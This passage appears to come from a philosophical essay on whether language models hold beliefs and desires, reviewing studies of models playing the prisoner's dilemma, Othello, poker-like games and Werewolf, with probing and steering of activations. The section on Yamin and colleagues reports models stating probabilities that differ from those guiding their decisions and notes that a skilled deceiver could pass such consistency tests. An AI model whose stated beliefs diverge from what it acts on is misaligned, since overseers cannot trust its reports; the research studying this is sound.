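A change of layout is a stricter test because it gives no hint about the other player. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Two copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every prompt gave the model a persona to play, a character who tries to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit, adjusts its strategy and stays competitive.

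The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a list with dashes, and a two-column table, and ran 30 matches with each. The next table shows how cooperation changed, in percentage points, when they replaced the paragraph with the list or the two-column table.

| | List instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
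| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

Pairs of GPT-5.2 players cooperated 98 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23 percent with the list, and each player earned about 1.5 fewer points per round with the list. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a gap of 76 percentage points for this model. That position paper drew on the same simulation settings, so it does not confirm the result independently.

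The wording differed slightly. In the paragraph, the character adjusts its strategy "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive", which may carry more weight. But the table also has this line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph. The extra emphasis could explain Gemini's results, where the list and table had the same effect, but not GPT-5.2's.

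The gap of 75 points exaggerates how much GPT-5.2's own disposition changed, because two players who respond to each other can amplify a small difference. If both play grim trigger and always open by cooperating, they cooperate in every round. If each instead picks its opening move at random, with equal odds, both open by cooperating in only a quarter of matches, and in the rest they soon defect for good. Changing only the opening move lowers their overall cooperation from 100 to 30 percent.

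To measure this effect, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four programs: tit for tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Replacing the paragraph with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation against these programs by an average of 27 points. The change was larger between two copies of the model than against the programs for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

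Replacing the paragraph with the table had the opposite result for GPT-5.2. It made almost no difference when two copies played each other, but changed cooperation by an average of 59 percentage points against the programs. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table. This is the largest possible gap, because always cooperating with this program earns 3 points per round and always defecting earns 5. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in every round with the paragraph and defected in every round with the table, including the first. With the same table, however, it nearly always cooperated with a copy of itself. Before the first move it had no evidence of how either opponent played, so some difference between the prompts for the two opponents must have caused its first moves to differ.

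### Instructions and records

Changes to the game's instructions had smaller effects. One version named the prisoner's dilemma and called the actions "cooperate" and "defect". A moralised version left out the name and offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. Both told the model to maximise its total points. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19 percentage points higher with the moralised version, while the other three models' rates changed by 9 percentage points or less.

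A third version described cooperating as safer but vulnerable and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding. This description is misleading, because a cooperator can get 0 points in a round, while a defector always gets at least 1. A model that believed it would have a false belief about the game, so its moves could reasonably change even though the prompt also stated the correct payoffs.

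The format of the record of earlier rounds had the least effect on cooperation. The researchers presented the record as a table or in sentences, with or without totals that the model could have calculated. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by at most 6 points, and Claude's and DeepSeek's by less than 3. Gemini's changed by up to 14 points, but its matches varied so much that this could have been chance.

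These results make it hard to say that language models in general are stable or unstable. DeepSeek hardly reacted to the list that greatly changed GPT-5.2's play, and GPT-5.2 hardly reacted to a new form of record. The figures may not apply to the stronger models that their developers had released by October 2026. To explain a model's moves by a desire, an observer has to test that model with changes relevant to that desire.

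### When expectations explain the change

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to a claim from changes that affect only how researchers carried out the simulation. Whether a change is relevant depends on the claim. A model's reaction to the friendship story refutes the claim that it treats friends and rivals alike, but may support the claim that it adjusts to what it is told about its partner. The layout of a persona is irrelevant to both claims.

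To find out how much of a wording effect comes from expectations about the other player, an experimenter could run three groups of sessions, with both wordings in each group. In the first, she would ask the model only for the probability that the other player will cooperate. In the second, she would ask only for a move. She should keep these questions in separate sessions because predicting first can change how a model plays, as it did for GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. In the third group, she would tell the model that the other player is a program that cooperates 80 percent of the time, and then ask for a move.

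Suppose a model estimates a 20 percent chance that the other player will cooperate when the story is about executives and an 80 percent chance when it is about friends, and the friendship story raises the model's own cooperation in the Stag Hunt by 40 percentage points. If the increase shrinks to 10 points when the prompt fixes the chance at 80 percent in both stories, different expectations probably account for most of it. In Snowdrift, the friendship story should lower the model's cooperation if expectations are the main cause. If the story raises cooperation in both games, even when the prompt fixes the probability, a researcher has to look for a different desire or a habit of associating friends with cooperation.

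She could tell these apart by describing friends who meet every week to play cards and enjoy trying to beat each other. A model that merely associates friendship with cooperation would still cooperate, while one that responds to what these friends want would compete.

The same method could show that layout affects expectations. When its instructions are formatted as a list, GPT-5.2 might predict that its partner will open by defecting, and defect for that reason. This would explain its moves but not fully answer the objection, because on Stalnaker's account a belief has to depend, under good conditions, on the facts it is about. A story about friends is at least some evidence of how a partner will behave, but dashes in front of the model's own instructions are not. An expectation that changed with the dashes would therefore be a poor candidate for a belief about the partner, even if it guided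 the model's moves perfectly.

### A new agent in every session

Defenders of beliefs and desires in language models can reply that the moves did not all come from one agent. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, mentions that the agent could be identified with a short-lived activation of the model in a particular chat. The instance that met executives would then be one agent, and the instance that met friends another. Differences between their desires would be no more incoherent than differences between two people's desires.

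If this reply is right, an instance keeps the same desires throughout its session. The results from the four games do not test this, because each move answered a new prompt. To test it, an experimenter would have to let one instance play several single-round prisoner's dilemmas under the business story, then describe the same game as a talk between friends and say that the other player and the payoffs have not changed. An agent that wanted only points for itself should still defect. If the instance switched to cooperation, and switched back when the experimenter mentioned business again, its desires would be no more stable than the model's.

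Someone who thinks the system has desires could explain a change in its moves by saying that the new description created a new agent mid-session. This explanation can be tested only if they say in advance how long an agent lasts and what would end it. Otherwise any sentence might create a new agent, and no behaviour could count against the explanation. An agent that lasts for a single answer is also useless for prediction, because its desires are gone before the next move.

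### One goal behind all the answers

Or the model may have a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and different wordings may call for different ways of achieving it. A user who writes about friends seeking a compromise probably wants to see one, while a user who writes about executives may want to see hard bargaining. GPT-4 could have pleased both users by playing as it did.

If this is right, the story should have no effect when the user says plainly that it is only decoration and that she wants the model to earn as many points as it can. The results for GPT-5.2 give some reason for doubt, since it was told to maximise its points under both the standard and the moralised instructions, and its play still changed. The effect of the persona's layout is even harder to explain. The user asked for a high long-term payoff in all three formats, but two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other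 earned much less when the persona was written as a list than when it was written as a paragraph.

Someone who explains the model's moves by a goal of pleasing the user would have to say what users who write lists want that users who write paragraphs don't. She could show the prompts to people and ask them what the writer was hoping for. If their answers predicted the model's moves, including moves under wordings nobody had tried, the goal of pleasing the user would help explain them. If she instead inferred what users want from how the model played, any result would fit her explanation. An observer makes the same mistake if he revises the beliefs he attributes to a chess computer after each move.

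### Is the model only playing at chat?

Frankish proposes a different single goal. He adopts Dennett's interpretationism, including its rule that we should credit a system with no richer beliefs and desires than we need to predict its behaviour. He thinks language models have a great many beliefs by this standard. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named the town of Berdychiv. It then gave fitting answers to questions it was unlikely to have encountered before, such as where a Balzac fan called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. Anyone who assumed that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of these answers.

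Frankish sees no reason to say that a language model wants to inform or warn anyone. When we predict what a person or an animal will do, we credit them with the desires they ought to have, given their needs, and a language model has no needs that it could satisfy by informing or warning people. A chess computer likewise doesn't play for enjoyment or company, so the simplest motive we can give it is a desire to play chess. Frankish thinks the simplest motive we can give a language model is a desire to play what he calls the chat game.

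In the chat game, a single player receives texts from an unknown source and has to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a reply should be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Frankish thinks language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but only one goal, which is to give cooperative replies.

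This proposal easily explains GPT-4's different replies. On this view, GPT-4 wanted to give a fitting reply in both sessions, rather than points in one and harmony in the other. The stories changed the rules of the chat game, and so changed which reply was fitting.

An experimenter could test the proposal by asking people which move would be the most fitting reply to each prompt, without telling them what the model did. Frankish's view predicts that the model will usually choose the same move they do. It also predicts that a paragraph and a list with the same content will get the same reply, because none of Grice's standards depends on list formatting. GPT-5.2's play is evidence against this second prediction. A defender could answer that the list changes the rules by making the instruction to be competitive more prominent, but then the table should have had a similar effect when two copies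 of GPT-5.2 played each other.

The model might just have played the chat game badly. Frankish compares language models to a program that has learned chess from transcripts of games by players of all skill levels and occasionally makes an illegal move. He expects mistakes, so one odd result does not refute him. But if every reply counts as either fitting or a mistake, the chat-game account no longer predicts anything. Its defenders would have to say beforehand which prompts are likely to cause mistakes, and what kind.

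Even if Frankish is right that a language model's ultimate goal is to reply appropriately, we can't predict its moves in a strategic game from that goal alone. GPT-5 cooperated in the first nine rounds of its ten-round matches and defected in the last. To predict this, we would have to add that, in this session, replying appropriately meant earning points, and that GPT-5 expected to lose out by defecting early. Frankish allows that a language model may have further desires that serve the chat game, though he describes them as desires to produce particular texts. His rule is to attribute as much as prediction requires. If we can only predict the texts in practice by assuming that GPT-5 was pursuing points, the rule supports crediting it with that aim for the length of the match.

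His case for a single desire also depends on the model producing only text. He accepts that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We credit people with more desires because their words fit into a much larger pattern of actions. An experimenter can reproduce a little of this by giving the moves consequences beyond the conversation. For example, she could let a model exchange its points for computing time on a separate programming task, and see whether it plays for points when it needs the time and stops when it has enough. If it did so under the business story, the friendship story and every layout of the instructions, a desire to finish the task would be a more useful explanation than a desire to give fitting replies.

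## Hidden cards and unknown opponents: beliefs decoded from inside the model

Letting a model spend its points would help to show what it wants, but an observer would still have to infer its beliefs from its moves. If the developer has released the model's internal settings, researchers can instead record the numbers the network computes while choosing a move and look among them for an estimate of something such as an opponent's hidden card. They can then change the estimate and see whether the move changes.

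### The board inside Othello-GPT

An early example is Othello-GPT, the small language model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player flips any of her opponent's discs that she traps in a line between two of her own. The researchers trained the network on lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Its only task was to predict a legal next move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a study of the same network, points out that this differs from training a program to win.

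The researchers trained probes to find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate model that tries to predict a fact using only the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

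The simplest probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network had only two activations, and a probe for "the opponent holds a high card" gave them weights of 2 and −1. If the activations were 1 and 3, the score would be 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and a negative score counts as a no. Training the probe means finding the weights that give the right answer most often. Real language models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

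An experimenter can also push the activations in the direction defined by the weights, which researchers call steering. If she adds 2 to the first activation and −1 to the second, they become 3 and 2, and the score rises to 4. If the network uses these activations to represent whether its opponent has a high card, it should now play as if the opponent has one.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways a probe alone could mislead us about Othello-GPT. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from that list. Or the network might represent the board in one set of activations while the probe reads it from others that the network doesn't use. Researchers tested this by editing the activations to change the colour of a square. Othello-GPT then changed its predictions to fit the edited board,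 even when the predicted moves were illegal on the real one.

Later work supports this result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on a collection of shortcuts.

### Four standards for calling something a belief

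An Othello player can work out the whole board from the list of moves, but a poker player has to guess her opponent's card, and other players may act differently on the same guess. A researcher who finds something in a model's activations that corresponds to the card therefore needs to know what would make it a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They recommend looking inside language models because the usual ways of measuring belief work poorly on them. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one to bet a dollar on. A language model can't receive the dollar, and we don't know whether it would care about it.

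Accuracy means the state a probe reads should usually be correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise the state could not help explain why the model does well. But accuracy is not enough, because other properties may coincide with truth in the test questions. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that separated true from false sentences more than 80 percent of the time. The sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negative ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations, the probe's accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

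Coherence means that the supposed beliefs should fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should not change how strongly the model believes it. A researcher can test this without knowing the truth. For example, she doesn't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. Coherence alone is also not enough to show belief, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent too.

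Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against it from one study, in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences. They require uniformity partly for practical reasons, because we could not read a model's beliefs on a new subject if the model encoded its beliefs about each subject differently.

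Use requires the model to rely on the state as a believer would when it decides what to write. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If an experimenter pushes its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

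It is generally hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because how it would use the belief depends on what it is trying to do. An honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs, but they say different things. Testing is easier in games, where the experimenter can calculate the best response to each belief.

### Three games with something to guess

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used games to compare what three open-weight models register about a hidden fact, what they say about it and how they act. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, which date from 2024 and 2025. They played three kinds of game:

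- In repeated matrix games, two players choose between actions A and B, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with randomly chosen payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
- In generalised Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20. They bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins.
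- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or by guessing the word.

The researchers gave the model the rules and the record of play and asked for its next move. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, and trained linear probes to read the hidden fact from them. They called what the probes read the model's internal belief. To get its stated belief, they gave the model the same information and asked it a direct question, such as which card its opponent was most likely to have.

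They did this for five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium in matrix games, the opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in The Chameleon. For the equilibrium, they used games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and gave the model no earlier rounds, so it had to find the equilibrium from the payoffs alone.

The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for every fact except the secret word. In some cases, the models' statements were hardly more accurate than always naming the most common answer. The secret word was probably an exception because the researchers used a cruder method to decode beliefs about it. They could not train an ordinary linear probe, which learns from the correct answers, so they measured how closely the activations resembled the model's own representation of each word on the list.

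Training may also explain some of the probes' success at decoding the opponent's strategy. The probes learned from about 2,600 matrix games with the right answers supplied, while the model stated its belief without such training. If a model always overstated the probability of A by ten percentage points, a probe could learn to correct the error. The comparison shows that the activations contain better information than the model's statements, but part of the difference may come from how the model turns an estimate into a number.

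Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probes were computing the hidden facts themselves. They trained a linear predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt instead of the activations. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, as expected, since anyone can estimate that by counting the opponent's moves. But it did no better than chance at estimating the equilibrium, while the probe did much better. The model must therefore have transformed the payoffs into something closer to the equilibrium before the probe read its activations.

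### More steps and more rounds

In another set of matrix games, the researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types, and varied how many steps it took to work out which.

In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's strategy. The first type might play A 28 percent of the time and the second 63 percent. A player only had to estimate how often her opponent had chosen A and see which figure was closer. In the two-step version, each type played differently in red and blue rounds, so she had to keep two counts. In the three-step version, the prompt gave each type's payoffs instead of his strategy, so she had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium before comparing this with her opponent's past choices.

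Guessing gives the right type half the time. With one step, the larger models' internal beliefs were right more than 75 percent of the time. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65 percent, and with three it stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The accuracy of the models' stated beliefs also fell. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the models don't seem to have held the answer in a form that linear probes couldn't read.

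The versions differ in the information they give as well as in the number of steps, and extra information can make the problem easier for a good reasoner. For instance, the two types may play almost alike in red rounds but differently in blue ones. The models did not benefit from the extra information, which suggests that they had trouble combining the two counts.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how the models' beliefs changed as evidence accumulated, a question that Herrmann and Levinstein had left open. Bayes' rule is the standard for such changes. Suppose a player thinks the two types in the one-step example are equally likely, and the opponent plays A. The second type is 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 times as likely as the first to do this, so the player should multiply the odds for the second type by 2.25, which raises its probability from 50 to 69 percent. If the opponent then plays B, the player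 should multiply the odds by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51, and the probability falls to 54 percent.

The researchers compared the two sides of this equation after every round:

log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)] = log [π_*z*(*a*ₜ) / π_*z*′(*a*ₜ)]

*b*ₜ(*z*) is the probability the player assigns to type *z* after round *t*, and π_*z*(*a*ₜ) is the probability that this type would play the action the opponent just played. The left side is the actual change in the log odds, and the right side is the change that Bayes' rule requires. Two measures compare them across many games, and a perfect reasoner would score 1 on both. The correlation shows whether beliefs move in the right direction and by more when the evidence is stronger, and the slope of the line relating the two sides shows whether beliefs move far enough.

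In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones, but both followed it less closely as the game went on. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games started near 1 and then fell, meaning its internal beliefs responded less to new evidence. With a slope of 0.5, an A that should raise the probability from 50 to 69 percent would raise it only to 60.

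This measure can exaggerate the problem when a player is already almost certain. If one type plays A 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, each A multiplies the odds of the first type by nine. After three As in a row, the probability of the first type is 99.9 percent, and a fourth A raises it to 99.98 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the fourth A should change the log odds as much as the first did, but a player who ignored it would hardly ever choose a worse action.

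The models may also remember some rounds better than others. In round 15, the researchers could read the opponent's first and latest moves most easily from Llama's activations, and its middle moves least easily. An opponent might exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a match and defecting in between. Stalnaker's condition is that a belief should depend on the facts it is about, and Llama's estimate of its opponent met this condition less well as the match went on.

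### Playing worse than one's own estimate

Suppose action A earns a player 6 points if her opponent plays A and 1 if he plays B, while action B earns her 3 or 4.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6 | 1 |
| Player chooses B | 3 | 4 |

If she thinks he will play A with probability *p*, choosing A is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. Choosing B is worth 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − *p*. A is better if *p* is greater than 0.5. If *p* is 0.7, for example, A is worth 4.5 points and B is worth 3.3.

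Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 matrix games, using the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. In about 95 percent of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model could expect from its own play.

The 95 percent includes every game in which a model lost expected points by giving the worse action some probability, even if it gave the better action more. In the example, a player who chooses A 90 percent of the time expects 4.38 points, only 0.12 less than if she always chose it, but the game would still count. The researchers still reached the same conclusion when they considered only each model's most probable action.

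Llama's play achieved 34.4 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. The best response to its internal belief would have achieved 96.2 percent of the remaining improvement, for a total of about 97.5 percent. Llama's internal estimate was therefore almost as useful as knowing the opponent's true strategy, but Llama did not play accordingly. The models also did worse than they would have by best responding to the beliefs they stated. Similarly, GPT-4 predicted that its partner would alternate in the Battle of the Sexes but did not act on that prediction.

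To test whether the internal belief influenced play, the researchers steered the models by pushing their activations along the probe's direction, towards a different opponent's strategy. They then compared each model's new choices with those it made when the record really showed such an opponent. Steering moved play closer to those choices in about 70 percent of the matrix games, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The effect was weaker elsewhere. For gpt-oss in poker, steering towards a higher opposing card did hardly better than chance. Steering also had no clear effect in The Chameleon, where the researchers used the same crude method as for reading the secret word.

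The 70 percent alone doesn't show that Llama and the others were acting on a belief, because the target was how the model plays against such an opponent, not how it should play. A model that tends to copy its opponent's most frequent letter would choose A more often when the record contained many As, and steering might trigger the same habit. To test for this, an experimenter could steer the model towards expecting A in both the game above and a second game that swaps the payoffs of the player's two actions. A player who wants points should become more likely to choose A in the first game and B in the second, while a model that copies would become more likely to choose A in both.

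When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed much more than when the models relied on it implicitly, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The models responded to the stated probability without reliably working out which action it favoured.

### A preference for the letter A

Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. When action A was the best response to Llama's internal belief, Llama often gave it a probability of more than 90 percent. When B was the best response, Llama gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. Llama still favoured A when the researchers listed B first.

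The internal beliefs were less sensitive than the moves to how the game was presented. They were about as accurate when the researchers switched the two letters or used Z and Y instead. When a story about two chief executives replaced the abstract game, they were still more accurate than the stated beliefs, though the smaller models became worse at estimating the opponent's strategy.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias, and the model became more likely to choose the better action when it was labeled B. This may have helped in games where the bias had been the main obstacle, though it did not reliably raise payoffs overall.

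### Newer models

Sobotka and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out between August 2025 and March 2026. The companies don't give outsiders access to these models' activations, so the researchers could only compare stated beliefs with moves. GPT-5 and Claude wrote out their reasoning before answering, but GPT-5.4 mini did not.

The two models that reasoned did better in almost every test of belief. They identified the opponent's type more often with two steps than with one, as a good reasoner should. Their beliefs still followed Bayes' rule less closely as the match went on, but the decline was slower, and they mostly lost the bias towards a letter. Claude stated in its written reasoning what it thought the opponent would do, which may have helped it choose accordingly.

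GPT-5.4 mini still had a bias, but towards B. In games with two actions, the best response to its own stated belief would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5 percent of cases. With three actions, this rose to 28.1 percent. The researchers ran this comparison only on GPT-5.4 mini, so the figures don't show how far GPT-5 or Claude departed from the best responses to their own beliefs. But they suggest that the gap between belief and action in the open-weight models is not a permanent feature of language models, and that it can be harder to see in simple games.

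### Is it a belief if it barely guides action?

Sobotka and colleagues avoid this question through their definition of belief. In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over facts that a player can't see. They define a model's internal belief as the best estimate of such a fact that a linear probe can read from inside the model when it is about to act. They say this need not be a belief in the philosopher's sense. They also don't assume that the model uses the estimate, because they want to measure how much it does. Under their definition, a model can have an accurate belief about its opponent and still ignore it when choosing a move.

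This definition is useful for finding out why a model plays badly. If the model's estimate is good but its move is poor, more practice at reading opponents won't help. But according to most philosophers' theories, whether a state is a belief depends on what it does.

On Stalnaker's definition, if a player isn't disposed to choose A in the game above, she either doesn't believe that her opponent will probably play A or doesn't want points, no matter how accurate the estimate in her head is.

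A representationalist has more room to credit Llama with beliefs, because an internal state can play the right role imperfectly. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, Llama's estimate of its opponent's strategy does very well on accuracy, fairly well on coherence insofar as new letters make little difference to it, and badly on use. Uniformity is hard to judge because the researchers trained a separate probe for each hidden fact, often on a different layer. In Llama they read the opponent's strategy from layer 10, his card from layer 20 and his type, in the one-step version, from layer 60. Nobody has shown that these estimates share a code, as uniformity would require.

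The probe may also find an estimate that the model does not use. Sobotka and colleagues reply that each part of the network starts by doing the same kind of arithmetic on the activations as a linear probe does, so the network can read whatever a linear probe can. They argue that if the network acts on a worse representation of the opponent, it is still failing to use good information that it has. They also point out that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so it would hold even if they had steered in the wrong direction.

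This reply shows that the information was available, but the opponent's moves were already in the prompt. A player might have a score sheet listing all 20 rounds of a game, in 14 of which her opponent chose A. If she never counts them, we would say that she could easily work out that he favours A, not that she believes it. A linear predictor given only the prompt predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so Llama's activations may have held little more information about it than the prompt.

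The equilibrium and the opponent's type are different, because the same predictor failed on both, so the model must have computed something itself. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to read around layer 30, and Llama's own next move became easier to read between layers 35 and 40, which is the order we would expect if it used the type to choose the move. But the researchers steered the models only towards a different strategy, not a different type or equilibrium, so we lack evidence that the models used the estimates they most clearly computed for themselves.

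Another result counts against the idea that the models acted on a belief about the opponent's type. When the prompts for all three versions included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response to the true type 94 percent of the time in the three-step version, and Qwen 86 percent. Both did better than in the one-step version, although their estimates of the type were worst in the three-step version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and the record of moves without first working out the type. If so, they played well without the belief an observer would most naturally attribute to them.

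An interpretationist has no reason to treat the decoded estimate as the model's belief if it doesn't help predict what the model does. She would look at the model's mistakes instead. Suppose Llama gives too much probability to B when its opponent plays A 70 percent of the time. At least three explanations are possible, and each predicts mistakes in different games.

| Explanation | Games in which the model should make mistakes |
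|---|---|
| It has an accurate belief but chooses carelessly | Mostly those in which both actions are worth almost the same |
| It chooses carefully but thinks the chance of A is only 40 percent | Those in which the better action changes somewhere between 40 and 70 percent |
| It prefers one letter to the other | Those in which the better action has the other letter |

The letter bias in Llama's play supports the third explanation, though Sobotka and colleagues think it accounts for only part of the lost payoff. An experimenter could remove most of the bias by playing every game twice, with the letters switched the second time, and averaging the model's choices. If the remaining mistakes mostly occurred where little was at stake, an interpretationist could attribute the accurate belief to Llama and describe it as a careless player. If they occurred where a careful player with a belief of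 40 percent would make the same mistakes, she should attribute that belief to Llama instead, regardless of what the probe decoded from its activations.

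## Werewolf: predicting many decisions from one degree of belief

When developers keep a model's internal settings private, researchers have to work from its outputs. They can ask the model many questions about the same hidden fact and see whether a single belief would explain all its answers.

Werewolf is a party game in which each player secretly receives a role. In one eight-player version, two players are werewolves and six are on the villagers' side. The six include a doctor, who can protect a player each night, and a seer, who can learn a player's role each night. Every night the werewolves choose someone to eliminate. The next day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote to expel someone, whose role then becomes public. The villagers try to expel the werewolves, who pretend to be villagers.

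Suppose Alex is the doctor, and on the first night the werewolves eliminate Kai, an ordinary villager. Six players remain besides Alex, and two of them are werewolves. Before anyone has said anything useful, Alex should think each of the six, including Jamie, has a one in three chance of being a werewolf. As the players accuse and defend each other, the probability Alex assigns to Jamie being a werewolf should change, and Alex's vote should depend on it.

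Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models answer questions about players like Jamie as if they had such a probability in mind. For each player, they inferred a latent belief, a single unobserved number representing the probability the model assigns to the player being a werewolf. They checked whether this number predicted the model's answers to other prompts about the same player.

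### When an agent knows more than it says

If you ask a model how likely it is that Jamie is a werewolf, the number it gives may have little to do with how it would vote. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (February 2026) proposed two tests of whether the probability an agent states is the belief it acts on. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one session and for a decision in another, with the same evidence in both.

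If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then someone who already knows the probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the decision. Suppose a model says "30 percent" about each of 100 players, and 30 of them are in fact werewolves. Its statements are as accurate as they could be on average. But suppose it votes like this:

| | Players | Werewolves among them | Share |
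|---|---|---|---|
| Model votes to expel | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Model does not vote to expel | 60 | 10 | 17% |

An observer can't tell these players apart from the stated probability alone, but can by also looking at the votes. Random voting would not produce this result, because about 30 percent of the players in each row would then be werewolves. The model must have used something in the transcripts that distinguishes werewolves from villagers when it voted, without including it in the stated probability.

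One objection is that the model might believe what it says but have odd desires. For example, it might enjoy expelling talkative players, and werewolves might happen to be talkative. Yamin and colleagues reply that no observer could distinguish such a taste from a belief about who the werewolves are, so they count it as part of the belief. They assume that the value of a vote depends only on the vote and on whether the player is a werewolf. This assumption also rules out explaining the votes by a desire to cast exactly those votes.

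The other test is whether decisions shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. A model that votes to expel 20 percent of the players it calls unlikely werewolves, 60 percent of those it is unsure about and 40 percent of those it calls near-certain werewolves is not acting on the probabilities it states. If there are more than two options, some can become more common and then less common as the probability rises. For example, a physician who can diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision may defer mostly when the probability of disease is in the middle. As that probability rises, her choices should still shift overall towards the options that are better if the patient is ill.

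Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests if and only if it behaves like some nearly rational agent who holds the stated belief. A nearly rational agent may choose partly at random, but it is more likely to choose better options. An observer can run either test without knowing what the agent wants, which is a great advantage with language models. But passing does not prove that an agent holds the belief, since a sufficiently skilled deceiver could pass too.

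The researchers applied the tests to four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one that reasoned at length and one that hardly reasoned. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but many of the failures were small. The researchers used a model's stated probability to predict whether a patient was ill. Also using the model's decision reduced the squared error of these predictions by an average of 15 percent for Llama, and by about 5 percent for DeepSeek and the version of GPT-5 that reasoned at length.

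In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six others, the evidence was compatible with decisions that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama clearly failed, in a task about children with fever.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a stated probability as one imperfect sign of a belief among many. A person who is fairly sure of something may say "70 percent" today and "75 percent" tomorrow without having changed her mind. They therefore asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case, with 500 cases in each of three domains:

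- In Werewolf, the cases were transcripts of games between leading language models, cut off partway through. The model saw what one player on the villagers' side could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. Nearly half of the players in the test cases were.
- In medicine, the model read a short profile of a real patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
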